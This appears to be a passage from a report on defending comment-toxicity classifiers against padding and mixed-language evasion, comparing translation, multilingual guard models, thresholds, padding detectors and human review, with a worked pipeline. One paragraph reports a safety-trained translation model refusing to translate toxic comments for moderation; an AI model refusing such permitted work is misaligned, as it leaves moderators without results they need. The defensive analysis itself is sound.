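Overlapping windows help when the two parts are close together. A site can also score the whole text and flag it if either that score or a segment's score is too high. This catches some threats spread over several sentences, but it still flags people who report abuse, because their complaints contain a high-scoring segment. Sending those complaints to a moderator makes more sense than removing them automatically.

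Splitting a comment and sending each part as a separate request is safer than relying on Perspective's span scores. In Google's specification, a request for span scores is only "advisory", and it works only if the model can score text at that level. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* describes the spans as sentences, but it is unclear from the specification whether the model scores each sentence in isolation. No published test shows whether span scores get around the 501-character limit. Splitting will also work on whichever service a site uses after Perspective closes.

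### Translating before classifying

A site with a good English classifier can translate comments into English before scoring them. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared this with scoring the original text. The study tested 27 combinations of translation systems and classifiers on ten datasets of human-written, human-labeled text covering 17 languages.

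The researchers distinguished between two kinds of classifier for the original language. Some were trained on data from the same source as the test data, a large advantage that few sites have. Others were trained on data from other sources. The table compares the best AUC for each kind with the best AUC after translation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Language | Original, trained on other data | Original, trained on the same source | Translated into English |
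|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Translation scored higher than classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages, lower in Arabic and Hindi, and the same in Hebrew. Both methods scored below 0.5 in Hindi, Hebrew and four of the 13 languages where translation did better (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu). A site couldn't use either method at those scores, so translation's advantage has practical value in only nine languages. When even the best of several classifiers does worse than chance, the labels or the data may be at fault.

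In three of seven languages, translation outperformed classifiers trained on the same source. It matched them in two and did worse in Spanish and Russian. The score of 0.99 for Amharic is suspiciously high, because the study translated it with a small general language model and Amharic had the least online text of any language tested.

Picking the best combination after seeing the results also favours translation, which had more combinations to choose from. But this doesn't explain all of its advantage, because translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers used the same classifier on the original and translated text. The gain was smaller for languages with less text online and worse translation software, and these include many of the languages that most need help.

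The translator can also refuse to translate toxic comments. Llama 3.1 8B, a safety-trained language model from Meta, refused some of them, and the classifier then received the refusal instead of the comment. Further training on translation examples reduced refusals in every language, and the retrained model translated all the previously refused comments in a sample that people checked. A dedicated translation system avoids the problem, and a site that uses a general model should check for refusals before relying on a low score.

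The study didn't test padding or deliberately mixed comments. Translation should prevent errors caused by an unsupported language if the software can handle mixed text. It won't remove the padding, though, because friendly Turkish words will still be friendly when translated into English.

### Training a guard model for several languages

A guard model that reads the original text avoids the extra step of translation and the errors it introduces. Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) at the software company ServiceNow describe one such model, with 8 billion parameters, in *AprielGuard*. They translated their English test sets into French, Canadian French, German, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese. The model did about as well in these languages as in English, except for a slight drop in Japanese.

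These conditions are easier than those on a forum. A machine translation of an English insult contains no local slang, and seven of the eight test languages are western European languages or varieties of them. The test includes neither Arabic nor romanised Hindi, on which the guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested did poorly. To do better on these, a provider probably needs examples that native speakers wrote and labeled, which cost more than translated ones.

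AprielGuard is also relevant to padding, because its training data included texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Kasundra and colleagues inserted harmful material into long harmless documents such as incident reports. The model detected 96% of the harmful documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, it detected only 78% and flagged none of the harmless ones. The test used only 282 documents, all made by the company, and included no other guard model. But the result suggests that training on long texts can reduce dilution without the extra requests that segment scoring requires.

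Translation is cheaper for a site that already has a good English classifier and needs to cover a few well-supported languages. A multilingual guard model suits a site with many mixed-language comments, because the site doesn't have to identify the language of each comment. No published test compares the two methods on the same padded or mixed-language comments.

### Lower thresholds and padding detectors

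The simplest response to falling scores is to lower the threshold, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Qwen3Guard shows this trade-off through its "controversial" grade, which operators can count as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). In tests by Kasundra and colleagues, the strict setting detected 94% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones, while the loose setting detected 87% and wrongly flagged 9%.

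The strict setting helped much more in *LongGuard*'s diluted texts. At about 4,000 words it detected 80% of unsafe passages, twice as many as the loose setting. At 32,000 words it detected only a third, so a lower threshold delays the failure but does not prevent it. Even the best threshold gave little protection against the hidden phrases in Yang and colleagues' 2026 study.

Another defence is to detect the padding itself. Berezin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell padded toxic comments from unpadded ones, and it reached an F1 of 0.99. Half the comments in that test were padded, and the added sentences came from film reviews, which stand out among Wikipedia comments. On a real site, padded messages would be rare. Suppose one comment in a thousand is padded, and the detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 comments, it would flag 100 padded ones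 and 999 ordinary ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged comments would be padded.

Padding alone doesn't break the rules, so a site shouldn't remove comments for it. The site can use a padding detector to decide which comments need segment scoring or a moderator. If it already scores segments, a simple way to detect padding is to subtract the whole-text score from the highest segment score. A large difference doesn't prove that anyone tried to deceive the classifier, but it identifies comments in which one part is much worse than the rest.

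### A second model and human review

Adding a second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Zhu and colleagues tested four systems on their altered texts based on Wikipedia comments. One was NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to AI applications, running on GPT-3.5.

| System | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
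| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 9% | 60% |
| OpenAI text-moderation-007 | 22% | 33% |
| Detoxify | 36% | 81% |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 3% |

If a site flags a text when either OpenAI or Detoxify does, and the two make independent errors, it will miss 0.22 × 0.36, or about 8%, of the altered toxic texts but also flag 87% of the altered harmless ones. If both systems miss the same texts, the second adds only false positives. Some overlap is likely, because Zhu and colleagues made the texts by attacking three small classifiers of their own, and other systems also misclassified them.

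Many sites save money by running a cheap classifier on every message and sending only those with borderline scores to a slower, more capable model. This doesn't work well against padding, because a toxic message with a lot of benign text added can score too low to reach the second model. Sites also need to send messages on for other reasons, such as mixed languages, an error, or one segment that scores much higher than the rest. They should also send a small random sample of low-scoring messages to find out what the first classifier is missing.

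Human moderators can recognise a quoted insult or a threat spread over two sentences, but only if the comment reaches them and they know the language or have a good translation. Paying them to read every comment is too expensive, so they are best used for comments on which the automated checks disagree.

### What customers can do and what only providers can do

Customers of a closed service can split texts, translate them, change the threshold, add a second model, and decide what happens after a language error, all without knowing how the classifier works. However, they have to pay for more requests, and a second vendor or translation service will see their users' comments.

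Only the provider of a hosted service can retrain its classifier, add languages to the training or increase the amount of text the classifier processes. The provider can also make customers' defences easier to use by publishing the real input limit, reporting the detected language, and returning an error when the classifier hasn't processed the whole text. A site that runs an open model such as Detoxify can do all of this itself, but it has to find the training examples and check each new version for extra false positives.

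### One comment through a combined pipeline

In this invented example, a comment has four sentences. The third is "You are an idiot" in English, and the other three are friendly remarks in Turkish. The site's classifier supports English but not Turkish. The site normally uses a threshold of 0.7, but it uses 0.8 for single sentences to limit false positives.

1. The software submits the whole comment and gets a language error. It records the error and holds the comment instead of treating the missing score as zero.
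2. It splits the comment into sentences and checks the language of each. The detector recognises the three Turkish sentences but returns "unknown" for the insult, which is only 16 characters long.
3. It translates the Turkish sentences into English and scores them between 0.02 and 0.05. It submits the unknown sentence with English declared as the language, because most of the site's users write in English, and gets 0.85.
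4. It puts the English version of the comment back together and scores it as a whole. The result is 0.40, which would have been low enough to publish.
5. The highest sentence score is above 0.8 and far above the score for the whole comment, so the software sends the comment to a moderator with the translation and the sentence marked. The moderator sees that the writer isn't quoting anyone and removes it.

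Translation alone would have produced the 0.40 and let the insult through. Splitting without translation would have found the insult but left three sentences unscored, any of which could have been abusive. The pipeline used three translations and six classifier requests for a comment that would normally need one request.

If the site did this for 100,000 harmless comments of four sentences each, and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of sentences, moderators would have about 800 extra comments to read. At 30 seconds each, that is nearly seven hours of work, not counting comments that the whole-text check flags by mistake.

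The pipeline would still miss the insult if the friendly words were in the same sentence, because the software would score them together. Splitting the text into overlapping windows of a few words could separate them, but the site would then have to score many more segments, each with less context.
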